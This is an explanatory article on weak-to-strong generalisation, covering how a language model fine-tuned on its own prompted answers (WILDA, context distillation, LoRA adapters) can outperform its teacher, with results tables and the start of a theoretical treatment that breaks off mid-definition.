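# Weak-to-strong generalisation and refined pseudo-labels in in-context learning

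## In-context learning, pseudo-labels and weak supervisors

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a machine learning model (the student) learns from the answers of a weaker source (the teacher) and becomes more accurate than the teacher. This is useful because rough answers are cheaper to get than correct ones, which require an expert, such as a radiologist to read each scan or a lawyer to read each contract. It also matters for the oversight of AI, because people may have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check, and their own judgements would then be the rough answers. A language model given a handful of worked examples in its prompt is one of the cheapest sources of rough answers.

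### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. That training also lets it pick up a new task from a few solved cases. Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews by sentiment and gives a model these three lines:

> Review: a warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
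>
> Review: the cast deserved a better script. Sentiment:

A capable model will most likely continue with "negative". The first two lines are demonstrations, which are labelled examples placed in the prompt, and the third is the query. Using demonstrations to do a task is called in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so the effect lasts only while the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

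Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the process inside three models of three to four billion parameters. They used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" so that the models could not have learned in training which label went with which kind of sentence. At each label's position, the model stores the label and the class of the sentence before it. Components called attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, then compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the matching label. Another group of about two dozen heads makes the model less likely to choose the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled that group, the model favoured that label. Position therefore affects the calculation, which makes it less surprising that the order of the demonstrations can change the answer.

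A model relies less on the demonstrations when they use ordinary labels. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites earlier findings that replacing the correct labels with random ones often lowers accuracy only slightly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The demonstrations may help mainly by showing which labels are allowed and what the answer should look like. A prompted model's answer then depends both on what it learns from the prompt and on how it already understood the words.

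In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested how much the order of examples in a prompt affects accuracy. They tried all 24 orders of four labelled film reviews on models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than chance. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. An order that worked well with one model did not always work well with another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

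Newer models seem to vary less in accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each and measured how much accuracy varied when only the set or only the order changed. Across models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation averaged 2.0 percentage points for order and 2.3 for choice of demonstrations. Order therefore mattered almost as much as choice, and for GPT-5-nano it mattered slightly more. Lu and colleagues had recorded standard deviations of roughly eight to thirteen points for GPT-2 models on film reviews. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, and Li and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a further source of variation, the decoding procedure, which turns the model's probabilities into words.

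So two people with the same model, the same task and equally sensible prompts can get different answers for the same review.

### Pseudo-labels, students and adapters

Suppose the person with the film reviews has ten thousand reviews and no labels. The prompted model can label every review, and its answers can serve as training data. A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model or a rule and used in training in place of a verified answer. It can be a single answer or a set of probabilities, such as 90% positive and 10% negative. Probabilities also give the student information about the teacher's confidence.

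Almost anything that produces labels can be the teacher. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a rule that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A prompted language model or a small model with some training on the task can also be the teacher.

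The student is usually a language model as well, and it learns by fine-tuning: further training on examples of one task, which shifts the weights in small steps until the model's answers come closer to the labels. Shifting billions of weights takes a great deal of memory, so many researchers train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is small. The layer then computes with

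$$W + BA.$$

If $m$ and $n$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the full matrix's roughly 16.8 million. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) introduced WILDA, a method for training a student on a prompted model's answers, and used LoRA adapters amounting to 0.1–0.3% of the model's parameters. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so one model can serve as teacher and student in turn.

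### Why a copy should be no better than the original

Fine-tuning on pseudo-labels rewards only agreement with the teacher. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 reviews and gets 600 right. A student that fits those labels perfectly also gets 600 right, with the same 400 mistakes. To get 700 right, it has to disagree with the teacher on at least 100 reviews, and training treats each disagreement as an error. The student gets no training signal on reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. Lang and colleagues describe the expectation that a powerful enough student should reproduce the teacher's labels exactly where they exist and do trivially badly elsewhere.

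A strong model trained on a weaker teacher's labels often outperforms the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) lists such gains in language understanding, reasoning and reward modelling, the task of predicting which answers people will prefer. It also cites work in which plain fine-tuning overfits the teacher's errors.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) makes the usual argument for hope, that a strong pretrained model already has the relevant abilities and the labels only need to draw them out. For example, a model that has read millions of reviews has some grasp of sentiment before it sees any pseudo-labels, so "label by sentiment" may be easier for it to learn than "label by sentiment, except in these 400 cases". This is only a conjecture about what is easy for a particular student to learn. A student would not benefit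 if it understood the subject too poorly or trained long enough to memorise the exceptions.

### Two meanings of "weak"

The idea has two ancestries, and the word "weak" comes down from them with two senses.

Self-training, the older line of work, trains a classifier on its own guesses. In *Self-Training* (2022), Amini, Feofanov and colleagues trace it to papers by Scudder in 1965 and Fralick in 1967. The classifier first learns from a few verified labels, then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, adds them to its training data, and repeats the process. The selection matters because, as Amini and colleagues note, if the classifier labelled everything in one pass, retraining would give a classifier that performed identically to the first. This is an early form of the puzzle of how a model trained to copy another's labels can outperform it. In 2013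 Lee applied the procedure to neural networks under the name "pseudo-label".

Weak supervision trains models on cheap labels of any kind. "Weak" refers to the labels, which are noisy and incomplete, whatever produced them. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built a system in which experts write short programs that each label an example or abstain. Snorkel estimates how reliable the programs are from their agreements and disagreements, combines their outputs into probabilistic labels, and trains a final model on those labels. On average, that model's performance came within 3.6% of that of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

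*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) applied the word "weak" to the supervisor and gave the effect its present name. This OpenAI study trained large language models on the labels of much smaller ones. In most earlier work with teachers and students, the student was no more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues wanted a far more capable student because the small model was meant to represent humans supervising a machine more capable than they are.

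The following year, Lang and colleagues applied the term "weak-to-strong generalisation" to supervision from coarse rules as well as from weaker models. Jukić and Šnajder applied it to in-context learning, where teacher and student are the same language model and the teacher is weak only in that it answers through a noisy prompt. Some later work uses the term even more loosely. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the paradigm as a weaker learner gaining from the imperfect supervision of a stronger source, which is nearly the reverse of what the OpenAI study tested.

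The distinction matters because the two kinds of teacher can make errors for different reasons. For example, a large model may label a sarcastic review positive with the demonstrations in one order and negative with them in another. Because this error depends on the prompt, training over many orders can help the student average it out. A small model that cannot recognise sarcasm will label the review positive in every order, so averaging does not remove the error. The student can correct it only if it learned to understand sarcasm in its own earlier training.

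Evidence about one case therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. When a student beats its own prompted self, it shows that a model can become more consistent in using what it knows. That gives little reason to think an evaluator could successfully supervise a model it does not understand. When a large student beats a small teacher, however, it may be using knowledge that a student of the teacher's size would lack. The cases overlap somewhat, because a prompted model also makes errors that no reordering removes. These are much more like the small model's errors, except that the student is likely to share them.

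### Measuring how much of the gap closes

A student that beats its teacher by ten points has done well or poorly depending on how much room there was. Burns and colleagues therefore compare it with a second benchmark, the strong ceiling: the score the same student would reach if it trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

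$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{teacher score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student's score equalled the teacher's, 1 if it equalled the ceiling, and −0.25 if it fell to 55%.

The PGR doesn't show the size of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A teacher at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling of 80% also give 0.5, but a chance difference of one point in the student's score would then move the PGR to 0 or 1. A PGR therefore means little without the three scores used to calculate it. It also applies to only one pair of models on one task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23,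 and that a team of AI agents then reached 0.97. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

More often, the student scores between its weak teacher and the ceiling model. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. Measuring that gap requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the teacher, student and ceiling model. An experimenter can get these labels by choosing a task with known answers. Someone supervising a model on problems that no person can check could not calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR).

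## Training a student on a prompted model's answers

The person with ten thousand unlabelled film reviews could put the same sixteen demonstrations before each review in the prompt. That is slow, because the model processes the demonstrations again every time, and the answers still vary with the order of the demonstrations. WILDA moves the demonstrations' effect from the prompt into an adapter. The prompted model answers some unlabelled reviews, and the same model then learns to give those answers without the demonstrations, so it no longer needs them in the prompt. Jukić and Šnajder (2024) called the method STICL in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning Through Self-Training*, and renamed it WILDA for the version they presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

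### One review through the training loop

One of a hundred unlabelled training inputs might be the review "the cast deserved a better script". The teacher's prompt contains the sixteen demonstrations, followed by the review and a question about whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next word should be the label. WILDA uses only the probabilities of the permitted labels. For this review, the teacher might assign 80% to "negative" and 20% to "positive".

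The student is the same model with a LoRA adapter switched on. It reads the review and the question but no demonstrations. LoRA training normally starts with the matrix $B$ at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing and the student answers as the bare model would, say 55% negative. Training adjusts the adapter to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for an input and $U$ for the set of unlabelled inputs, the quantity to reduce is

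$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x \in U} \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}([D; x]),\ f_{\text{student}}(x)\big),$$

where $[D; x]$ means the demonstrations followed by the input. The cross-entropy $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ compares the teacher's probabilities $p$ with the student's probabilities $s$ over the possible labels $y$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(p, s) = -\sum_y p(y) \log s(y).$$

For this review, the loss is 0.64 when the student assigns a 55% probability to negative and 0.55 when it assigns 65%. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at 80%, then rises back to 0.64 at 95%. It therefore penalises the student for being more confident than the teacher as well as for being less confident.

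Training makes ten passes (epochs) through the hundred inputs. The teacher runs with the adapter off, so its answers do not change as the student learns.

Jukić and Šnajder tried three ways of handling the sixteen demonstrations. WILDA-F keeps them fixed throughout. WILDA-S shuffles their order for each epoch. WILDA-R draws a new set for each epoch, so it needs a pool of more than sixteen labelled examples.

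Shuffling has a simple mathematical effect. Suppose the teacher gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for one review under $K$ different orders. Because the cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's probabilities, the average loss over those orders is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{CE}}(p_k, s) = -\sum_y \bar{p}(y) \log s(y), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k.$$

This is the loss for a single teacher whose answer is the average $\bar{p}$. If the teacher gives "negative" a probability of 80%, 70% and 40% under three demonstration orders, the student's target is about 63%, so the one bad order doesn't flip the label. Ten epochs sample only ten of the roughly 21 trillion ways to arrange sixteen demonstrations, but a few samples are enough to make the average stable.

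### Separating the demonstrations from the input

The "latent shifts" in the paper's title are the changes that demonstrations cause in a model's internal numbers. If those changes formed a separate part of the calculation, one could compute and store them once, then add them whenever the model processes a new input. Earlier researchers looked for such a part inside the attention heads, and Jukić and Šnajder work through a 2023 derivation by Dai and colleagues.

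An attention head gives each token (a word or piece of a word) two vectors. The key determines how strongly other positions attend to that token, and the value is the information it passes on. Let the columns of $X_d$ represent the demonstrations' tokens and those of $X_x$ the tokens of the new input. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn these into keys and values. For the position it is working on, the head also computes a vector $q$, compares $q$ with every key, and mixes the values accordingly:

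$$f(q) = W_V [X_d; X_x]\ \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K [X_d; X_x])^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention is the approximation that drops the softmax and the scaling. Each value then multiplies only its own key, so the product breaks into two sums:

$$f(q) \approx \underbrace{W_V X_x (W_K X_x)^\top}_{W_{\text{ZS}}}\, q \;+\; \underbrace{W_V X_d (W_K X_d)^\top}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\, q = (W_{\text{ZS}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q.$$

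$W_{\text{ZS}}$ (for "zero-shot", meaning without demonstrations) depends only on the input, and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ only on the demonstrations. The second matrix looks like a change to the model's weights. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example $x_i$ with error signal $e_i$ adds the matrix $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights. Applying these additions to a new input $x$ gives $\sum_i e_i (x_i^\top x)$, which has the same form as linear attention, with training examples as keys and error signals as values. On this view, demonstrations act like a temporary round of training, so it is natural to try storing their effect in real weights.

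With the softmax back in place, the two parts no longer add. Let $a_d$ be the head's output if it attended only to the demonstrations, $a_x$ its output if it attended only to the input, and $\lambda$ the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. Then, exactly,

$$f(q) = \lambda\, a_d + (1 - \lambda)\, a_x.$$

If the demonstrations receive 90% of the attention, the input's own contribution shrinks to a tenth of what it was, whereas in the linear version it would stay the same. The share $\lambda$ also depends on $q$, so it varies between inputs. From the second layer on, the vectors in $X_x$ carry information from the demonstrations, because the first layer mixed it in. Jukić and Šnajder add that the derivation ignores the feed-forward layers, the activation functions and the residual connections, which perform much of a transformer's computation.

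They therefore match the network's final answers, which depend on all of these components, and do not try to match its internals. The student can reach the teacher's answer in any way its adapter allows.

The comparison includes two methods that operate on the model's internal activations. In-Context Vectors runs the demonstrations through the model, extracts vectors from its hidden states (the numbers passed between layers), and uses them to shift later answers. Batch-ICL runs each demonstration separately and combines the resulting attention outputs. With Llama 3, In-Context Vectors scored below ordinary prompting on all nine tasks. Batch-ICL beat ordinary prompting on seven tasks but scored more than seven points lower on elementary mathematics.

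Jukić and Šnajder later write the student's hidden state as a sum as well:

$$h(x \mid W_{\text{ZS}} \oplus W_{\text{ICL}}) = h(x \mid W_{\text{ZS}}) + \Delta h_{\text{ICL}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{ZS}}$ now means the base model's weights, $W_{\text{ICL}}$ the adapter's, and $\oplus$ the combination of the two. The shift $\Delta h_{\text{ICL}}$ is the hidden state with the adapter minus the hidden state without it, so the equation would hold even if the adapter's weights were random. It can be used to calculate the shift after training, but it isn't evidence that the adapter has isolated what the demonstrations contributed.

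*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests a stricter version of the idea, in which the demonstrations add one fixed vector per layer whatever the input is. Replacing four demonstrations in the prompt with such vectors kept 64% of the demonstrations' gain on one group of tasks ("traits") and 46% on another ("transformations"). A LoRA adapter reduced to its own fixed vectors kept 87% and 89% of its gain on the same groups. So the effect of demonstrations depends a good deal on the input, more than the adapter's effect does. The adapter was not trained by WILDA's procedure, but the result suggests that an adapter does not simply store the computation that the prompt produces.

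### How much the student gains

Jukić and Šnajder tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Phi 3 mini (3.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on nine datasets. Seven come from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. In SST, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews. In RTE and MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two sentences or two questions, respectively, mean the same thing. The other two datasets, elementary mathematics and a miscellaneous set, are multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The scores below are for Llama 3 with sixteen demonstrations and a hundred unlabelled inputs, averaged over ten runs.

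| Task | No demonstrations | Prompted teacher | Student, fixed | Student, shuffled | Student, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 62.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| SST | 79.1 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| QNLI | 64.3 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| MNLI | 59.9 | 68.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| CoLA | 44.6 | 58.5 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 62.5 |
| MRPC | 63.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| QQP | 61.1 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 |
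| Elementary mathematics | 31.5 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 44.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 62.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |

(CoLA uses a correlation coefficient and MRPC and QQP use F1, which combines precision and recall. The rest are percentages of correct answers.)

Every student in the table beats the teacher that labelled its data. On RTE, the shuffled student starts from a model with 62.3% accuracy, trains on the answers of one with 75.1%, and reaches 86.0%, making over two-fifths fewer errors than its teacher. The largest gain is 11.9 points according to the paper's text, but the scores give 10.9 for the shuffled variant. The average gain over the nine tasks is about five points. The resampled variant beats the shuffled one on RTE and MNLI by no more than half a point, and its RTE scores had a standard deviation of three points.

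The other two models show similar results. The shuffled student gained an average of about 4.4 points with Phi 3 and 6 with Llama 2, whose RTE score rose from 69.2 to 81.9. The shuffled student was not always the best method. On QQP with Llama 2, it scored 68.2, while Batch-ICL scored 69.1.

Each fixed student learns from one order of one set of demonstrations, so it cannot average out the effects of order. It still gains about 3.5 points on average, roughly two-thirds of the shuffled student's gain. Averaging over orders therefore explains only a minor part of the improvement, at least on these tasks.

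Extra training alone does not explain the student's gain. Pattern-based fine-tuning, which trains an adapter by phrasing the task as text to complete, scored below ordinary prompting on six of the nine tasks. However, the student has seen a hundred more inputs from the same task than the prompted teacher, and even without labels these show it what the sentences are like. The study does not include the prompted model's own answers averaged over ten orders, which would have been a useful comparison. The closest it has is Batch-ICL, which combines sixteen one-demonstration calculations and reached 77.8 on RTE.

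### Order, choice and merged adapters

The student's scores also depend less on the choice of demonstrations than the teacher's do. Across the ten runs on RTE, the standard deviation was 6.5 points for the teacher and 0.6 for the shuffled student. Jukić and Šnajder then used the same sixteen demonstrations in 50 runs and varied only their starting order. The shuffled student's standard deviation was between 0.22 and 1.28 points, depending on the task. On the miscellaneous questions it was 0.97, compared with 2.87 for ordinary prompting and 2.07 for the fixed student.

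The shuffled student would be expected to do well here, since the training procedure discards the starting order after the first epoch. The fixed student is more informative because it trains on a single order and still varied less than the teacher on those questions, so training reduces the variation somewhat even without shuffling. Li and colleagues found smaller order effects in newer models, which leaves less for WILDA to remove.

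Adapters also offer a way around the limited length of a prompt. Jukić and Šnajder split a large set of demonstrations into groups of sixteen, trained one adapter on each group, and summed the adapters' parameters. The order of the groups cannot matter, because addition gives the same result in any order. Why the sum should work is less obvious. If $B_1 A_1$ and $B_2 A_2$ are two LoRA adapters, summing their matrices gives

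$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2 + B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1,$$

and neither training run had any influence on the last two products as products. In practice the merged adapters did well. With Llama 3, the RTE score rose to 87.1 with two groups, 88.4 with four and 92.8 with eight. Elementary mathematics rose to 51.5, 53.5 and 57.0.

Eight groups contain 128 labelled examples, so much of this gain may come from the number of labels. In a fairer comparison, with the number of labels held constant, Jukić and Šnajder tested a single adapter holding 32 demonstrations against two merged adapters holding 16 each. The single adapter scored higher on RTE (87.9 against 87.1) and QNLI (83.1 against 81.5), while the merged pair scored higher on CoLA (68.4 against 64.6). The merged pair was also much less stable on QNLI, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points against 0.9. Merging seems workable when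 the demonstrations do not fit in one prompt, but there seems to be little reason to split a set that does fit.

In the same experiment, going from 16 to 32 demonstrations barely changed the teacher's scores, which went from 75.1 to 75.3 on RTE and from 43.5 to 43.0 in mathematics. The student trained on its answers improved more, from 86.0 to 87.9 on RTE and from 49.5 to 56.5 in mathematics. A teacher's score is evidently a poor guide to how useful its answers are as training data. One possible reason is that the extra demonstrations improved the teacher's probabilities but rarely changed its top answer.

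Jukić and Šnajder also checked whether the content of a demonstration ends up in the adapter. They trained each adapter on one demonstration and asked the student to repeat it word for word, although the student had seen only the teacher's answers and never the text. For a demonstration that began "Proves once again he hasn't lost his touch", the student wrote that the man "hasn't missed a beat". The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. Raw BERTScores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so the paraphrases are better evidence than the averages. Someone who shares an adapter may therefore also be sharing the examples behind it, which is a concern if those are medical notes or private messages.

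### When training pays for itself

An adapter takes time to train, but each query then runs faster than one with demonstrations in the prompt. With Llama 3, Jukić and Šnajder found that a query with sixteen demonstrations takes about 120 times as long as one without. Training on a hundred inputs takes as long as about 2,100 sixteen-demonstration queries. If one such query is the unit of time, $N$ queries take $N$ units by prompting and $2{,}100 + N/120$ with the student, including training, so the two are equal at about 2,118 queries. For the ten thousand film reviews, prompting would take 10,000 units and the student about 2,180.

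The break-even point depends on the set-up. If a server kept the processed demonstrations in memory and reused them, prompting would be faster, and training would need more inputs before it saved time. The shuffled variant cannot reuse its teacher's answers between epochs, because the order of the demonstrations changes, so ten epochs over a hundred inputs need a thousand long-prompt answers. Someone with only five hundred reviews would save time by prompting, and would have to decide whether the extra accuracy from training was worth the longer wait. WILDA also needs unlabelled inputs. A hundred seems to be enough for sentiment, where 200 raised the score from 96.1 to 97.2 and 500 gave no further gain.

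A user can still put demonstrations in the student's prompt. When Jukić and Šnajder took a student that had learned from sixteen demonstrations and put sixteen more in its prompt at test time, its scores rose slightly on all nine tasks. On elementary mathematics it reached 51.0, though a student trained on all 32 reached 56.5 with no demonstrations in the prompt. The effect could be different when the prompt repeats material the student has already learned. *When Context Returns* (2026) notes that the usual training does not constrain the student's behaviour in that situation, and proposes a penalty that keeps its answers with the context close to its answers without it.

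### Context distillation

The loop would work just as well if the teacher's prompt held instructions or a long document instead of labelled examples. Training a model to behave without some context the way it behaves with that context is called context distillation, and the method is older than WILDA. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues trace it to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and by Snell, Klein and Zhong in 2022.

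In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong gave the teacher a prompt with detailed instructions, explanations and examples, and gave the student a much barer one. Both began with the same weights, so the student could learn only from the difference between the prompts. In one application, the teacher worked through a problem step by step on a scratch-pad. They kept only its final answer, and the student learned to produce it directly.

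Jukić and Šnajder do not cite this work and present WILDA as a form of self-training. By the definition in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), however, WILDA is context distillation, because the same model serves as teacher and student and only the teacher sees the prompt. Their contribution is to reshuffle the demonstrations and to ask why the student outperforms the teacher. Earlier work on context distillation aimed mainly to train a student that reproduces the teacher's behaviour.

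The student often outperforms the prompted model in other settings too. Ye and colleagues used prompts containing either a model's notes on problems it had already attempted or carefully tuned instructions. With standard context distillation, the student beat a prompted model of the same size in all eleven comparisons. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% without the prompt and 72.2% with it, while the student scored 75.2%.

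Ye and colleagues also propose a different loss. Cross-entropy training is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. This pushes the student to give some probability to every answer the teacher might produce, including ones the student cannot produce well. The student also trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own, including any mistakes. In their method, the student writes the answer, and the teacher, which sees the context, scores each word. The loss is the reverse divergence, which favours the answers to which the teacher gives the highest probability. This raised the medical score to 76.7%. The change would probably matter less for WILDA, because its answers are one token long and its student never has to continue its own mistakes.

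The student's gains in the mathematics and game experiments are probably overstated, because Ye and colleagues saved a version of the student every two steps for fifty steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. This selected the best of 25 versions using the test questions themselves, an advantage the prompted model did not have. A lead of two points on mathematics could be partly luck. The leads on medical questions, which run from 4.5 to almost 10 points, are harder to attribute to luck.

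They attribute the student's lead in the mathematics and game experiments to its training on problems the prompted model had no access to. WILDA's student may benefit from its hundred unlabelled inputs in the same way. They also found that the teacher should stay fixed. When teacher and student shared weights and changed together, accuracy on a box-pushing puzzle fell from 53.9% to 18.8%, and training sometimes broke down altogether. WILDA avoids this by switching the adapter off whenever the model acts as teacher.

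### Newer models and faster adapters

The most direct replication comes from the same laboratory, at the University of Zagreb. In *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025) ran WILDA on three newer models as a baseline for a new method. They used all of MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With sixteen demonstrations, WILDA raised the MMLU score from 66.5% to 71.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 59.2% to 62.6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 72.3% to 76.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains on ARC-Challenge were between 3 and 4.4 points. These gains are smaller than the jump on RTE, but they are about the size of WILDA's earlier average gain and appear on every model. The effect on a frontier model is unknown, since neither this group nor Ye and colleagues trained a student with more than about eight billion parameters.

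WILDA's main practical drawback is that every new set of demonstrations needs its own training run. Jukić and colleagues address this in their new method, CompAs, by training a second network, the generator, to read a set of demonstrations and output an adapter directly. They also train it so that the adapters for two sets add up to the adapter for both sets together. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sum of four adapters, each generated from four demonstrations, reached 72.2% on MMLU, slightly above WILDA's 71.5%. With a single group of four demonstrations, WILDA did better, at 68.8% against 66.7%.

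Other work extends the same idea beyond labelled examples. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains one adapter for each written skill in an AI agent's library, so the agent can load the adapter instead of reading the instructions. *Doc-to-LoRA* converts a context into an adapter without a separate training run, and can also give a text-only model information from images.

CompAs also includes a case in which the student does worse than its teacher. Its loss function has three terms, which train the student to match the prompted teacher, make adapters add up, and allow the demonstrations to be reconstructed. When Jukić and colleagues kept only the matching term, the MMLU score for sixteen demonstrations fell to 61.2%, about five points below the prompted teacher. Part of the drop is surely due to summing adapters that were not trained to be summed. Even so, training a student to match a prompted teacher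 does not guarantee that it will do as well as the teacher.

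## How a student can correct its teacher's errors

Averaging over the order of demonstrations explains only part of WILDA's gain, so a student must have some other way to improve on its teacher. The two-word rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible" is a simpler case because it has no randomness to average away. A student trained on its labels can still become more accurate than the rule. According to Lang and colleagues, a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without also getting other inputs wrong.

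### Why noise is the wrong model

Much of the theory of learning from wrong labels assumes that a random process flips some of them. In the simplest version, every negative review has the same chance of carrying a positive label, say 11%, whatever its text. Among a hundred similar negative reviews, about 89 then have the right label, so a student with enough data can learn the most common label for each kind of review and be right nearly everywhere.

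The two-word rule makes a different kind of error. It always gives a positive label to a negative review that calls a film "an incredible waste of money". The chance of a wrong label is 1 for that review and 0 for a negative review containing "horrible". Because the errors follow from the text, a student can also learn them by attending to the word "incredible". Lang and colleagues conclude that the usual noise models do not describe supervision by a rule or by another model. They also reject an assumption that Ratner and colleagues made in 2016, that the pseudo-label and the text are independent once the correct label is known. The assumption fails here because the text completely determines the pseudo-label.

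Theory that ignores the student has a related weakness. Lang and colleagues apply a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues to a rule that has the same error rate, $\alpha$, on both classes. On the reviews the rule labels, the bound on the student's error is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 36% for a rule that is wrong 10% of the time. The bound is correct but doesn't explain why a student's error would be lower than 10%.

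### Scattered and clustered mistakes

A set of 100 negative reviews might consist of ten groups of ten, with the reviews in each group paraphrasing one another. For example, one group might include "sitting through it was a horrible chore" and "sitting through it was an incredible chore". In each group, nine reviews contain "horrible" and one contains "incredible", so the rule gets 90 of the 100 right.

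Now suppose that the student always gives paraphrases the same label, so it has to label each group as a whole. Calling a group negative means disagreeing with the rule on one review, and calling it positive means disagreeing on nine. Training penalises disagreement, so the student calls all ten groups negative, which is the closest that any student that treats paraphrases alike can get to the rule's labels. It disagrees with the rule on ten reviews and makes no errors, because those ten are exactly the reviews that the rule mislabels.

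Suppose instead that the ten mistakes are all in one group, so that every review in that group contains "incredible" and none of the other ninety do. The rule is still right 90% of the time, but the student can now copy it perfectly while treating paraphrases alike. Training will lead it to do so, and it will get the same ten reviews wrong.

Whether the student improves on its teacher therefore depends on both the teacher's accuracy and whether the mislabelled reviews are close to correctly labelled ones. Closeness is partly determined by how the student represents the reviews. A small teacher that cannot recognise sarcasm will consistently mislabel sarcastic reviews. If the student also represents sarcastic reviews as a separate group, those errors will form a cluster and the student will copy them. A stronger student, with better earlier training, may represent "a triumph, if you enjoy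 watching paint dry" much as it represents "a very dull film", which gives the sarcastic review a correctly labelled neighbour.

### Neighbourhood, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues turn each part of this picture into a definition. Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of an input $x$ and $\tilde{y}(x)$ the teacher's label. The covered set $S$ contains the inputs to which the teacher assigns a label. The analysis takes one correct label at a time, so $S_i$ stands for the covered inputs whose correct label is $i$. These divide into $S_i^{\text{good}}$, where the teacher is right, and $S_i^{\text{bad}}$, where it is wrong. The teacher's error rate is

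$$\alpha_i = P(S_i^{\text{bad}} \mid S_i),$$

and the theory assumes that it lies between 0 and one half.

The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of inputs that count as close to $x$. It might contain every fluent paraphrase of a review, or every input within some distance of it in a model's internal representation. The only requirement is that if one input is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first. For a set $U$, $\mathcal{N}(U)$ is the union of its members' neighbourhoods.

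Robustness describes how a classifier $f$ treats neighbours. Let

$$r(f, x) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big)$$

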